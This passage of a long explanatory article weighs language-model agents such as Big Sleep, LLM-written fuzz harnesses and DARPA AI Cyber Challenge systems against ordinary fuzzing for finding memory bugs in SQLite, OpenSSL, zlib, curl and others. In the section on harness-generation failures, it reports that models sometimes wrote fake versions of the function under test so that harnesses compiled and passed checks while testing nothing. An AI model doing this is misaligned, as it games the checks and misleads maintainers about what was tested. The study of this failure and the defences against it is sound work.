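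### The agent's path to the bug

The agent started from a commit that made a large change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, which are features such as `generate_series` that behave like tables. Its output suggested that the planner might mishandle some conditions in these queries, and the agent began reading the functions involved.

The agent then ran a modified version of a test that came with the commit. The test failed because it needed an extension missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent searched the source for a built-in virtual table to use instead, found several, and picked `generate_series`. It was still trying to test the planner, but the planner calls `seriesBestIndex` for queries on `generate_series`, and the assertion in that function failed.

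Until then the agent had been vague about the error it was trying to trigger. After the crash it traced the failure to the column number, worked out that a condition on the row identifier would supply −1, and wrote a test for that case:

```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The query generates the numbers from 1 to 10 and selects the row whose identifier is 1. The bug was only loosely related to the original commit, which the team said is also common when humans do variant analysis. The model's existing knowledge of SQLite seems to have helped at least as much as the commit did. In other runs, the model often used `generate_series` without first looking up which virtual tables were available.

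The team published this successful run but not the number of unsuccessful ones or the cost of the experiment, so we can't compare the computation the agent used to find the bug with what a fuzzer would need.

### Why fuzzers had missed it

With such a short query, one would expect a fuzzer to have found the bug already. The team looked into this and found that the fuzzers had barely touched the faulty code:

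- The OSS-Fuzz harness left out the `generate_series` extension, so the program it tested didn't contain the bug.
- Another harness, kept in SQLite's own source code, had an older copy of `seriesBestIndex` without the mistake.
- SQLite's collection of AFL files included a setup for the command-line program, which did contain the bug, but few people seemed to use it.

Either the assertion or AddressSanitizer would have reported the error, so an oracle was available. Part of the agent's advantage came from the people who set up the experiment, because they gave it the command-line program. The agent could not have triggered the bug in the build that OSS-Fuzz was testing.

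AFL was also no longer SQLite's main fuzzer. According to SQLite's testing documentation, better fuzzers replaced it in July 2019. The developers' own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, changes the query and the database file at the same time. It runs continuously on about 16 processor cores and tries about 500 million cases a day. Project Zero's post doesn't mention dbsqlfuzz, so it's unclear from the post whether dbsqlfuzz could have reached `generate_series`.

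### The 150 CPU-hour test

The gaps in the harnesses explain why nobody had found the bug, but a fuzzer with the right harness might still have found it easily. To check, the team followed SQLite's instructions for fuzzing the command-line program with AFL, and made sure the starting corpus contained `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL hadn't found the bug after 150 CPU-hours.

The team then tried to make the task easier, for example by adding the necessary words to AFL's dictionary. They concluded that AFL could find the bug quickly only if its corpus already contained an input very close to the crashing query, because code coverage was a poor guide. As with the JavaScript bug that Smith described, an input adds coverage when it is the first to use `generate_series` or the first to filter on a row identifier, but perhaps not when it is the first to combine the two.

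This is good evidence that the bug wasn't trivial for AFL, but AFL suits SQL poorly, as the team acknowledged. Most of its mutations break the grammar of a query, and SQLite rejects the result before doing anything interesting with it. A grammar-based fuzzer avoids much of this waste by building queries from the rules of the language. Several tools that handled SQL better already existed:

- *SQUIRREL* (2020) introduced a database fuzzer that combined coverage feedback with mutations designed to keep queries valid.
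- Maik (2023), in *Assertion violation and Heap Buffer Overflow*, a post on SQLite's forum from a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, reported four apparent bugs found with grammar-based fuzzers. Two were buffer overflows.
- Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has its own fuzzers that generate structured SQLite queries.

The team did not report trying any of these. *FuzzySQL* (2026) later compared a database fuzzer that uses a language model against Squirrel and two other specialised tools, which it treated as the state of the art.

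A grammar-based fuzzer that randomly picked one of 50 tables and one of 50 columns to filter on would combine `generate_series` with the row identifier about once in 2,500 queries, or about every six seconds at 400 queries a second. However, the fuzzer's rules would have to include `generate_series`, and the OSS-Fuzz harness did not include it.

The length of the AFL run matters too. If AFL triggers the bug once every W CPU-hours on average, at a steady rate, the chance that it misses the bug in 150 CPU-hours is e<sup>−150/W</sup>. If W is 50, this chance is about 5%, so the bug is probably at least that hard for AFL to find. If W is 300, the chance is about 61%, so AFL could easily have missed a bug that it would find in 300 CPU-hours on average. The 16 cores that SQLite's developers run dbsqlfuzz on complete 300 CPU-hours in less than 19 hours.

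The team compared its result with Zalewski's success in 2015 and suggested that AFL had reached a "natural saturation point" on SQLite. That may be true of SQLite's older code, but it doesn't explain why AFL missed this bug, because the faulty code was new and AFL had hardly run it. The team called its results highly experimental and thought it likely that "a target-specific fuzzer would be at least as effective" as the 2024 agent at finding vulnerabilities, but it offered no experiment to support that judgement.

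### Later finds and production use

Big Sleep's next prominent find was also in SQLite. In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that the agent had used information from Google's threat intelligence group to identify a critical vulnerability that attackers were about to exploit. Google refused to explain how this had worked, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. The attackers already knew about the flaw, so somebody had found it without Big Sleep, and the intelligence may have made it considerably easier for the agent to find. The case shows a practical benefit for defenders but provides little evidence about whether a fuzzer could have found the bug.

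In August 2025 Google announced 20 more vulnerabilities in open-source software, initially without details. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* names the multimedia library FFmpeg and ImageMagick among the affected projects. One FFmpeg bug from that summer closely resembled the one in `parse`. A patch in openSUSE's software archive, which credits Big Sleep, shows that FFmpeg appended a slash to a string without reserving space for it, so it wrote one byte past the end of an array. AddressSanitizer could have detected that write, so the difficulty for a fuzzer would have been reaching the code or producing the right input.

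Fuzzers were still finding plenty of bugs in FFmpeg at the time, so an AI find there didn't mean that fuzzing had run out of bugs to find. In *fuzzer and security issues*, a message to FFmpeg's developers, Michael Niedermayer counted 17 open security vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz and mentioned Big Sleep's reports as a new source of work. Both were helping to delay the next release.

Other finds that autumn varied widely in importance. It's FOSS describes one in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format used by a 1995 *Star Wars* game. At the other extreme, BTW Media reports that Apple's security notes for a November 2025 release credited Big Sleep with several fixes to WebKit, the engine inside its Safari browser.

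By 2026 Big Sleep was part of Chrome's routine testing. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep and another agent, CodeMender, check code changes every 24 hours. In May 2026 the two systems stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production. Google doesn't say how many of those its fuzzers would have caught before release. It still considers fuzzing especially effective for bugs triggered only by a combination of seemingly unrelated operations.

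Of these later finds, only those in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, came with a full comparison to fuzzing. Groß (2026) made that comparison in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, based largely on six months of production results. Independent researchers would struggle to run their own because, as *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) points out, Google hasn't disclosed Big Sleep's architecture. The agent in that paper found a V8 bug with the same root cause as one of Big Sleep's earlier finds, but in a different part of the engine, where Big Sleep had apparently missed it.

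## Fuzz harnesses written by language models

OSS-Fuzz had missed the SQLite bug that Big Sleep found, partly because the OSS-Fuzz harness left out the faulty code. Since 2023, another team at Google has used language models to fill such gaps. The model writes a harness, and an ordinary fuzzer with ordinary sanitizers then uses it to search for bugs.

The original reason for having language models write fuzz harnesses was to save labour. Google (2023) reported that OSS-Fuzz covered only around 30% of a project's code on average, and adding harnesses looked like the best way to raise that figure. But each harness took manual work, and many maintainers are volunteers. In an early trial, a model's harnesses raised line coverage of the XML library tinyxml2 from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to do the same, and several years to do it for every project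 in OSS-Fuzz.

### From a draft to a bug report

The system first picks a function to test, using a tool called Fuzz Introspector that finds promising code which the existing harnesses barely run. It then describes the function to a language model. Google divides the rest of the work into five steps:

1. Draft a harness.
2. Compile it and fix any errors.
3. Run it and correct obvious mistakes in the harness.
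4. Run the corrected harness for longer and triage any crashes, which means working out what caused each one.
5. Fix the vulnerabilities.

In August 2023 the model handled only the first two steps, and its earliest drafts didn't compile. Google released the framework as OSS-Fuzz-Gen in January 2024. By that November the model could do the first four steps, using prompts that now included type definitions, existing unit tests and the places where other code used the function. Google automated the last step in July 2026. Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would pass memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects to CodeMender, which proposes a patch for a Google engineer to review.

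The November 2024 results included 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. The new harnesses had also increased coverage in 272 C and C++ projects, up from 160 in January, and reached more than 370,000 lines that no harness had run before.

Some of the largest gains came where people had done very little. Google's most striking example went from 77 covered lines to 5,434. A coverage table in Ecosyste.ms' *google/oss-fuzz-gen*, a copy of the framework's documentation, identifies the project as oneDNN, a library for neural-network calculations. The old harnesses had compiled only 210 lines of it. Coverage of mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, rose from zero to 34,493 lines with the new harnesses.

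The same documentation lists 30 bugs found by September 2025, and 28 of them are memory errors of the kinds that sanitizers detect. Nineteen are reads outside the bounds of an array or buffer. The new harnesses therefore changed which code the fuzzers could reach, but the kinds of bug they could detect stayed mostly the same. The work also did not require an especially strong model. According to SC Media, an early Google coding model called code-bison wrote the harnesses behind all 26 bugs announced in 2024.

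### A two-decade-old bug in OpenSSL

The most prominent of the 26 was CVE-2024-9143, in the cryptography library OpenSSL. Some elliptic-curve cryptography does its arithmetic in a finite field called GF(2<sup>m</sup>), whose elements are polynomials written as strings of m bits, with each bit a coefficient. Multiplying two of these polynomials can produce one that is too long for m bits, so the software divides the result by a fixed "field polynomial" and keeps the remainder.

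For a field with 16 elements, x<sup>4</sup> + x + 1 is a suitable field polynomial. A field polynomial can't have smaller factors, so its constant term must be 1. If the constant term were 0, as in x<sup>4</sup> + x, the polynomial would be divisible by x.

OpenSSL has low-level functions that let a program supply its own field polynomial. These functions could read or write outside an array if the polynomial's constant term was 0 (OpenSSL, 2024). Google thought the bug had probably been there for two decades and that none of the existing human-written harnesses could have found it.

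Most of the difficulty in finding this bug was probably in having the right harness. According to the advisory, every relevant protocol that OpenSSL's developers knew of either limits users to standard curves or encodes the polynomial in a way that can't represent a bad one, so a harness that feeds certificates to OpenSSL could run forever without triggering the bug. To find it, a harness has to call the low-level functions directly and build the polynomial from the fuzzer's bytes. Half of all bit strings end in 0, so the fuzzer would then often produce bad constant terms, although other checks might reject many of those inputs.

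The bug was also less severe because ordinary protocols couldn't reach it. OpenSSL couldn't rule out that an attacker could use it to run code remotely, but thought vulnerable applications were unlikely to exist. It rated the bug Low and left the fix for the next scheduled releases. The Hacker News (2024) gave it 4.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which counts as medium. People with limited time had good reason to fuzz certificates and network messages first, so the missing harness may reflect sensible priorities more than a lack of skill.

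### A new bug in a function that already had a harness

The framework also found a bug in cJSON, a small library for reading the JSON data format. This time a human-written harness already existed for the function that contained the bug.

C programs usually mark the end of a string with a zero byte, but cJSON also has a call that takes the string's length instead. OSV's *CVE-2023-53154* (2025) describes a bug that appeared when a program used this call on a string that stopped just after a comma. The function `parse_string` read past the end of the buffer while looking for the next name. A zero byte at the end would have made that read safe, so a harness that always adds one can run every line of `parse_string` without triggering the bug. OSV rates the bug's severity at 2.9 out of 10.

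As with slot 255 in `parse`, a coverage report shows that a line ran but not what was in memory at the time. The program's earlier calls also matter, and the harness fixes those in advance. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the compression library zlib. One harness set up a data stream and called `deflate`, the compression function, so a list of tested functions would include `deflate`. But the part of `deflate` that handles an optional file header runs only if the program has already called `deflateSetHeader`. The harness never called it, so no input could reach that code.

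### HarnessAgent, QuartetFuzz and FuzzAgent

Three research systems from 2025 and 2026 try to give the model a better understanding of the library before it writes a harness, and they check the result more strictly than OSS-Fuzz-Gen did.

*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first examines how existing systems fail, using 85 functions from 29 OSS-Fuzz projects. Models sometimes wrote a fake version of the function they were supposed to test. Such a harness compiles, runs without crashing and passes the usual checks, but it tests only the fake. When DeepSeek V3.2 was given little information about the project, 24 of its 61 passing harnesses contained fakes. Examples of how other code used the function raised success rates more consistently than any other kind of information.

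HarnessAgent lets the language model look up definitions, uses and set-up functions while writing a harness. It rejects any harness that redefines the function it is supposed to test, and it distinguishes mistakes in the harness from problems with the project's build. With three attempts per function, it produced a working harness for 88% of 65 C functions and 81% of 178 C++ functions. OSS-Fuzz-Gen did so for about 55% in each language.

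Yang and colleagues then fuzzed 11 libraries with 1,854 of HarnessAgent's harnesses, running each harness for an hour. They found 15 new bugs, or about one for every 124 hours of fuzzing, including buffer overflows in the image library Exiv2 and the remote-login library libssh.

QuartetFuzz tries to prevent bad harnesses from reaching the fuzzer at all. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, set four requirements:

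- The harness has no bugs of its own, such as data left over from the previous run.
- It calls the library's functions in a valid order, with valid objects, and cleans up afterwards.
- It uses the public interface where possible, since internal functions may rely on checks that the public ones perform.
- Its entry point leads to code that an attacker might plausibly target.

One agent picks the features to test, and another researches the rules for using them, citing a line of source code for each rule. A third writes the harness and then designs inputs to break it. When Sheng and colleagues left out these inputs, the number of usable harnesses fell from 96 to 84 out of 100. The 12 additional failures all compiled and ran but never reached the function they were meant to test.

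Lyu and colleagues' FuzzAgent automates the whole job, including building the library and collecting seeds. After each run, it uses the coverage results to plan the next harness, which is how it dealt with the missing header in zlib. Starting from source code alone, it set up fuzzing for 20 libraries at an average model cost of $3.17 each.

FuzzAgent provides the most direct comparison with existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. Its harnesses reached 45% more branches in total and found 102 new bugs, 90 of which the libraries' developers have acknowledged or fixed. OSS-Fuzz's harnesses found none in the same experiment, not surprisingly after years of use. This suggests that FuzzAgent found the bugs because of its new harnesses and not because of extra computing time.

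The exception was OpenSSL, where OSS-Fuzz's harnesses covered 35,983 branches, about twice as many as FuzzAgent's. People had already written many harnesses for that project.

### Crashes caused by the harness

A crash under a fuzzer normally proves that something is wrong, but the fault may be in the harness. Lyu and colleagues describe a false crash in libaom, a video library. The harness let the fuzzer choose between two image formats, one of which stores colour at a lower resolution and needs less memory, but the harness always allocated the smaller amount. When the fuzzer picked the other format, the library read past the end of the buffer. AddressSanitizer reported the overflow several calls deep inside libaom, which made it look like a library bug.

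Many crashes from generated harnesses are false positives, although the rate depends heavily on the system and the stage at which researchers count them. *CKGFuzzer* (2024), for example, reports that its system's crash analysis attributed 168 of 199 unique crashes to misuse of the library. Lyu and colleagues tested two earlier harness generators, PromptFuzz and PromeFuzz, alongside their own.

| System | What researchers counted | False crashes |
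|---|---|---|
| CKGFuzzer | 199 unique crashes | 84% |
| HarnessAgent | 58 crashes in 11 libraries | 74% |
| QuartetFuzz | 81 crashes before triage | 54% |
| QuartetFuzz | 42 reports to developers | 5% |
| PromptFuzz | 89 suspected bugs after filtering | 94% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 suspected bugs after filtering | 99.7% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 suspected bugs after filtering | 20% |

The PromeFuzz figure is somewhat uncertain. Its developers had reported that nearly 90% of the bugs left after filtering were real, according to Sheng and colleagues, but Lyu and colleagues confirmed only one of 316. The two tests used different models to judge the crashes, and perhaps different libraries. QuartetFuzz's 5% is slightly low because it includes 11 reports as correct that developers hadn't yet answered. Developers rejected two of the 31 they had answered, or about 6%.

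Harness generators that don't use language models also produce false crashes. Sheng and colleagues cite an older one called Hopper, which infers the rules for calling a library, and 51% of its crashes were spurious. But language models make it easy to produce thousands of harnesses, and someone has to deal with the resulting crashes. When Sheng and colleagues asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together, 58% never replied. Those who did were mainly concerned about trust, because they had received convincing reports from earlier tools of bugs that turned out to be in the harness.

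One remedy is to sort the crashes afterwards. *Orion* (2025) describes an agent that separates harness faults from real bugs and groups duplicates. FuzzAgent reruns each crash in a debugger, reads the values in memory and looks for the library rule they might break. In the libaom case, this would show the mismatch between the format and the allocated memory. Sorting can discard real bugs. CKGFuzzer, for instance, treats unclear cases as misuse, although a manual check of a tenth of the crashes it labelled as misuse found no mistakes.

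Other remedies act earlier. FalseCrashReducer, which *SAFuzz* (2026) mentions, builds constraints into the harness so the fuzzer makes fewer invalid calls. QuartetFuzz's checks caught 44 harness faults before anyone reported them as bugs.

Sheng and colleagues also applied those checks to 586 harnesses already running in OSS-Fuzz and found faults in 53, or 9%. Developers confirmed 45 of them. Fourteen of the faults produced false crashes, and others made the fuzzing less effective. One OpenSSL harness called functions in the wrong order, and correcting it exposed a read past the end of a buffer in code for the old DES cipher. That bug had been there for more than 25 years. OpenSSL already had a harness for this code, so the usual measure of the baseline, whether a project has been fuzzed, would have been misleading.

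### Missing labour or a scarce skill

These results may mean that fuzzing could always have found these bugs, but nobody had written the harnesses. Ordinary fuzzers triggered the bugs and ordinary sanitizers detected them. A model that was already weak by late 2024 wrote the harness that exposed the OpenSSL bug.

QuartetFuzz's comparison with human-written harnesses also supports this reading. Sheng and colleagues took 100 good harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, told the system which function each one tested, and had it write replacements. Both sets averaged 17.7% line coverage in ten-minute runs. The replacements cost $1.65 each, so the model's advantage was price and speed. On this view, a large budget for human fuzzing experts could have produced similar finds years ago.

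The other reading is that the scarce skill is understanding an interface well enough to use it correctly. Researchers had tried for years to automate harness writing without language models, and misuse of the library was a persistent problem. Experienced developers wrote the faulty production harnesses, and others had reviewed their work. Knowing that `deflateSetHeader` must come before `deflate`, and that the header must stay in memory until compression finishes, takes some understanding of zlib. When Lyu and colleagues turned off the part of FuzzAgent that works out such dependencies, the average harness covered about half as many branches.

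This understanding helped QuartetFuzz find a bug in the Unicode library ICU. Its research agent studied how ICU creates and destroys the objects that convert text from one script to another. The agent's notes helped the system write a harness that exposed a use of freed memory, which ICU's developers have fixed. The fuzzer still triggered the bug, but the model had done some of the reading that a human auditor would do.

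The models add a lot to the fuzzing that projects actually had, and the best evidence is that FuzzAgent found 102 bugs where the existing fuzzing found none. Their contribution looks more like a large saving in skilled labour when compared with what experts could have done. The 100-harness comparison is the closest test of that, but it measured coverage rather than bugs, and it gave the model the target. Models also seem able to choose targets. In a separate test, QuartetFuzz received only a description of a feature, and in 35 of 40 cases it identified the function that human experts had chosen. None of these studies gave experts the same libraries and budget and counted how many of the bugs they found.

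A good harness also stays useful after the model has written it, because OSS-Fuzz can run it on every later version of the project at little cost to catch new bugs. Kilian and Ingram argue that continuously scanning large projects with frontier models is still too expensive for most maintainers, which is one reason Google keeps its traditional fuzzers running.

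## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems to find and patch vulnerabilities using any mix of fuzzing, symbolic execution and language models. Harness generators, by contrast, always use a language model to prepare the test and a fuzzer to search. The competition succeeded the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge but used real open-source software in C and Java. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in mid-2025.

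### How the final worked

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include organisers and members of three finalist teams, gives the most detailed account of the final. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in projects from OSS-Fuzz, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of the bugs by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model couldn't recall them from its training data.

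Tasks were either full scans or delta scans. In a full scan, systems had 12 hours to find bugs anywhere in the project. In a delta scan, they received a recent code change and had six hours, and only bugs introduced by that change counted. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models over about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), one of the finalists, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction.

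Every scored task came with working harnesses and sanitizers. To prove a bug, a system had to submit an input that made one of the harnesses fail, for example by crashing or timing out. The final therefore mostly tested whether a system could reach the state that triggers a bug. It did not test how systems handle a missing harness, which was the problem in many of the earlier cases.

A triggering input earned one or two points and a patch three to six, with more for faster submissions. Teams also earned points for judging warnings from static analysers and grouping related findings correctly. If a share r of a team's submissions on a task were correct, the organisers multiplied its score by 1 − (1 − r)<sup>4</sup>, so a team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6%. Because patches and grouping were worth so much, the number of bugs a team found is a better measure of discovery than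 its score.

### Results and costs

Together, the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted bugs and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 22 of the planted bugs (37%) and one real bug in SQLite (DARPA, 2024).

Team Atlanta won the final with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. The compiled files for one Wireshark task took up about a terabyte, which probably crippled both runners-up. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many vulnerabilities as the winner but came sixth, largely because a software error blocked most of its patches.

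DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task is a successful triggering input, patch, assessment or group of findings, not a bug. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models, which at $152 per task implies nearly 2,400 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only about 590 submissions without duplicates, and one team sent more than 1,200 inputs for a single planted bug, so the $152 average probably includes many repeats. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and found 43 vulnerabilities, or about $2,400 each, including the cost of patching.

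### Real bugs in SQLite and Commons Compress

DARPA also credited the finalists with finding 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. Maintainers had found and patched one of the C bugs in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities across ten projects.

Team Atlanta's *Vulnerability Analysis* recounts how the team's system, Atlantis, found and patched the semifinal's SQLite bug without human help. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three SQLite bugs: an off-by-one read, a use of freed memory and a crash in an extension called LSM1. The LSM1 crash happens when two tables refer to the same file by different paths. SQLite treats them as separate databases, so closing one empties the file while the other still has it mapped into memory. A program has to load LSM1 separately, so a harness that doesn't load it can't reach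 the bug.

Another find was in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for compressed files. One of its decompressors follows links between entries in a table, and a malformed file can make two entries point to each other. The decompressor then loops between them, moving backwards through an output array until it passes the beginning and Java throws an exception.

These finds show that the systems worked on bugs nobody had created for the competition. They are weaker evidence of an advantage over fuzzing, because the organisers added some projects to OSS-Fuzz for the competition, and nobody has reported testing a fuzzer alone on the same bugs.

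### What fuzzing found by itself

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on each harness that led to a planted bug, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They repeated this three times and counted a bug as found if any run triggered it.

| Planted bugs | Total | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by finalists | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
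| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

By subtraction, fuzzing alone found 32 of the finalists' 54 bugs (59%), plus two that every finalist missed. The finalists still had a substantial advantage, mostly in Java, where inputs have more complicated structures and OSS-Fuzz's default seeds are worse.

Of the 22 bugs that only the finalists found, 15 were in delta scans, where the code change showed roughly where to look. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this advantage. Two teams also used directed fuzzing, which steers mutations towards chosen code, but it didn't lead either team to a delta-scan bug that every other team had missed.

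Other bugs required inputs that random mutation rarely produces, such as a spreadsheet with particular contents or a PDF containing a form. Some programs decoded or decompressed the input before using it. If a fuzzer changes a byte of compressed data, the program will usually reject the whole block. A model that has read the code can write a short Python script that builds the bug-triggering data and then compresses it.

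Zhang and colleagues gave fuzzing alone an advantage by running it on the right harnesses, while the finalists had to divide their resources among all of them. But longer runs, another fuzzer or better seeds might have found more vulnerabilities, and Zhang and colleagues don't present their result as a general limit on fuzzing.

### How the finalists divided the work

The table combines the numbers of vulnerabilities that Kim and colleagues report with the descriptions and spending figures from Zhang and colleagues.

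| Team | Bugs found | Spent on models | Main ways of producing triggering inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | $29,400 | Several fuzzers, concolic execution and model agents |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | $1,100 | Fuzzers, with seeds from models |
| Theori | 34 | $11,500 | Model agents, supported by fuzzers |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | $21,100 | Fuzzers and model-written inputs |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | $12,200 | Mostly models, with basic fuzzing in parallel |
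| Shellphish | 28 | $2,900 | Fuzzers with model-written grammars, and model agents |
| Lacrosse | 1 | $600 | Fuzzers, with seeds from models |

Theori's system started with possible bugs, some from a static analyser. Its agents filtered these. One agent then tried to reach the suspicious code, and another tried to trigger the fault. Failed attempts became seeds for the fuzzers. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models and gave cheaper ones small, well-defined jobs, such as writing programs that generate seeds.

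42-b3yond-6ug had the most surprising result. It relied on fuzzing and spent just $1,100 on models, which it used only in supporting roles, yet it found 41 vulnerabilities. At least seven of those were planted bugs that Zhang and colleagues' fuzzers had missed, so a little help from a model, together with improvements to the fuzzing itself, may have made a large difference. Comparisons between teams are unreliable, though, because several systems broke down partway through. Lacrosse's total was low mostly because a crash stopped its whole system.

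Only Team Atlanta used concolic execution. The team says that even SymCC and SWAT, leading tools for C and Java, weren't ready for large programs. SymCC failed to compile 161 of 411 C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, and the team reduced the failures to two.

SymCC also had models for only about 30 functions in the standard C library. When a program called a function without one, such as the function that receives network data, SymCC treated the incoming bytes as fixed values instead of unknowns. Team Atlanta detected missing models by running the program on two different inputs and comparing the conditions SymCC recorded. If the same condition contained different constants in the two runs, those constants should probably have been unknowns. A language model then wrote the missing function model in Python. The team added 13 such models before the competition, but the language model made so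 many mistakes that the team didn't use this method in the final.

### Which component found which bug

Kim and colleagues provide the only detailed breakdown by component that any finalist appears to have published. It covers 118 triggering inputs that passed verification.

| Component of Atlantis | Verified inputs | Share of the 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fuzzer supplied with the task | 58 | 49.2% |
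| Existing seed files | 9 | 7.6% |
| Concolic execution | 2 | 1.7% |
| Input formats inferred by a model | 8 | 6.8% |
| Agents that chose possible bugs and wrote inputs for them | 7 | 5.9% |
| Dictionaries written by a model | 0 | 0% |
| Separate system for C | 18 | 15.3% |
| Separate system for Java | 15 | 12.7% |
| Unknown | 1 | 0.8% |

The ordinary fuzzer and the seed files account for 57% of the inputs, and the mainly model-driven components for at least 13%. The separate C and Java systems combined several methods, so their 33 inputs can't be assigned to either group. The same report's appendix lists 48 harnesses with verified inputs. Only the ordinary fuzzer succeeded on 23 of them, and only a model-driven component succeeded on four, including one for curl's file-transfer code.

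These figures are based on which component produced the final input. The components shared their inputs, so the fuzzer may sometimes have received credit for mutating a seed that a model had written. The 118 inputs include several for the same bug, and some logs were incomplete. The table is good evidence that fuzzing contributed heavily to finding bugs, but it doesn't show how many Atlantis would have found without its models.

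Even less evidence is available for the other teams. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reports that All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain produced about 90% of its triggering inputs through direct model reasoning, but this was a best guess based on interviews held before the results. Zhang and colleagues had access to the competition's logs and still couldn't determine why systems succeeded or failed. The best test would run the teams' techniques on one platform and remove them one at a time, but they considered this too expensive for their study.

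### FuzzingBrain V2

In May 2026, Sheng, Chen and colleagues released *FuzzingBrain V2*, a rebuilt version of the All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain team's system. In their test, it found 36 of the final's 40 C bugs, at an average cost of about $50 per bug.

The system's central idea is the "suspicious point", a structured claim that a particular piece of code contains a particular kind of bug. For `parse`, the claim might be that after the tag check, nothing limits the slot number before it reaches the table. The description refers to branches and operations instead of line numbers, which models often get wrong.

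In a full scan, the work proceeds as follows:

1. One agent divides the program by feature, such as reading image headers.
2. Another reads the functions one at a time and reports anything suspicious, accepting many false alarms.
3. A verifier traces how data reaches each point and rejects the point only if it is certain that no bug is there.
4. A fourth agent writes Python code that produces possible triggering inputs. Failed inputs go to a fuzzer, which mutates them while the agent prepares its next attempt.

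A second fuzzer explores more broadly in the background, using model-written seeds. Some of those seeds target code the verifier has rejected, and they recovered one bug that it had wrongly dismissed.

The background fuzzer was the first to trigger 21 of the 36 bugs, and the targeted, model-guided search found the other 15. Sheng and colleagues then switched off each in turn. Without the background fuzzer, the system still found 35 bugs, including nearly all of those the fuzzer had triggered first, but took roughly twice as long. Without the targeted search, it found only 19.

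Nineteen bugs is a low estimate of what fuzzing can find by itself. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzers found 30 of the same 40 bugs, using more computing time and no language model. Against that baseline, FuzzingBrain V2's lead falls from 17 bugs to six. Sheng and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. It found 26 bugs, fewer than Zhang and colleagues' fuzzers, even with up to two hours of human guidance per task.

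The 36 bugs that FuzzingBrain V2 found include the two C bugs that neither the finalists nor Zhang and colleagues' fuzzers had found. Both are in curl, and both can be reached only through transformations of the input. For one of them, the input had to be encrypted correctly, and the agent worked out how by reading the key and the encryption method in the source code. In another hard case, the program could use 60 as an index into an array with 60 entries. This happened only for a leap second, an extra second occasionally added to the clock, and the program accepted only certain historical ones. The agent tried different dates until one worked.

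FuzzingBrain V2 had some advantages over the finalists. Sheng and colleagues specified which harness and sanitizer it should use for each bug, and its models were newer. DARPA had also planned to publish the challenges soon after the final, so they may have been in those models' training data.

Outside the benchmark, FuzzingBrain V2 found 41 new vulnerabilities in 19 projects that belonged to OSS-Fuzz or could run on its infrastructure. Developers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23. The paper's abstract gives a lower total of 29 in 12 projects. One bug was in a Unicode library's conversion function, which wrote to a buffer supplied by the caller before checking its size. The library's existing harness called a different variant of the function that always allocated enough memory. FuzzingBrain V2 generated a harness for the vulnerable variant, so at least this find depended on adding a missing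 harness. Sheng and colleagues didn't test whether a fuzzer with the new harness would have found the bug just as easily.

### Planted bugs and crash-based scoring

Fuzzing's 54% success rate on the planted bugs probably overstates the share of long-surviving bugs it could find, because the planted bugs had not already survived years of fuzzing. The organisers also made many of the bugs in Wireshark, systemd and the proxy program shadowsocks easy to trigger, because they wanted to test patching.

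Other features of the competition favoured language models. In delta scans, the changes containing planted bugs were 163 to 1,407 lines long, short enough for a model to read closely. A few bugs were artificial backdoors that the organisers had labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking contests.

Under the scoring rules, an input that triggered a logic bug earned no points if no sanitizer recognised the bug. Java sanitizers can detect some broken rules, such as a file name that leads outside its permitted folder. Systems could also miss detectable bugs. One systemd bug crashed only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded inputs that triggered it. In the PDF library PDFBox, one easily triggered timeout kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach deeper bugs.

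A system could also identify a bug correctly without triggering it. According to Team Atlanta, Theori's system produced three correct patches without any triggering input, so a comparison based only on crashes would miss those discoveries.

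## Old bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg and OpenBSD

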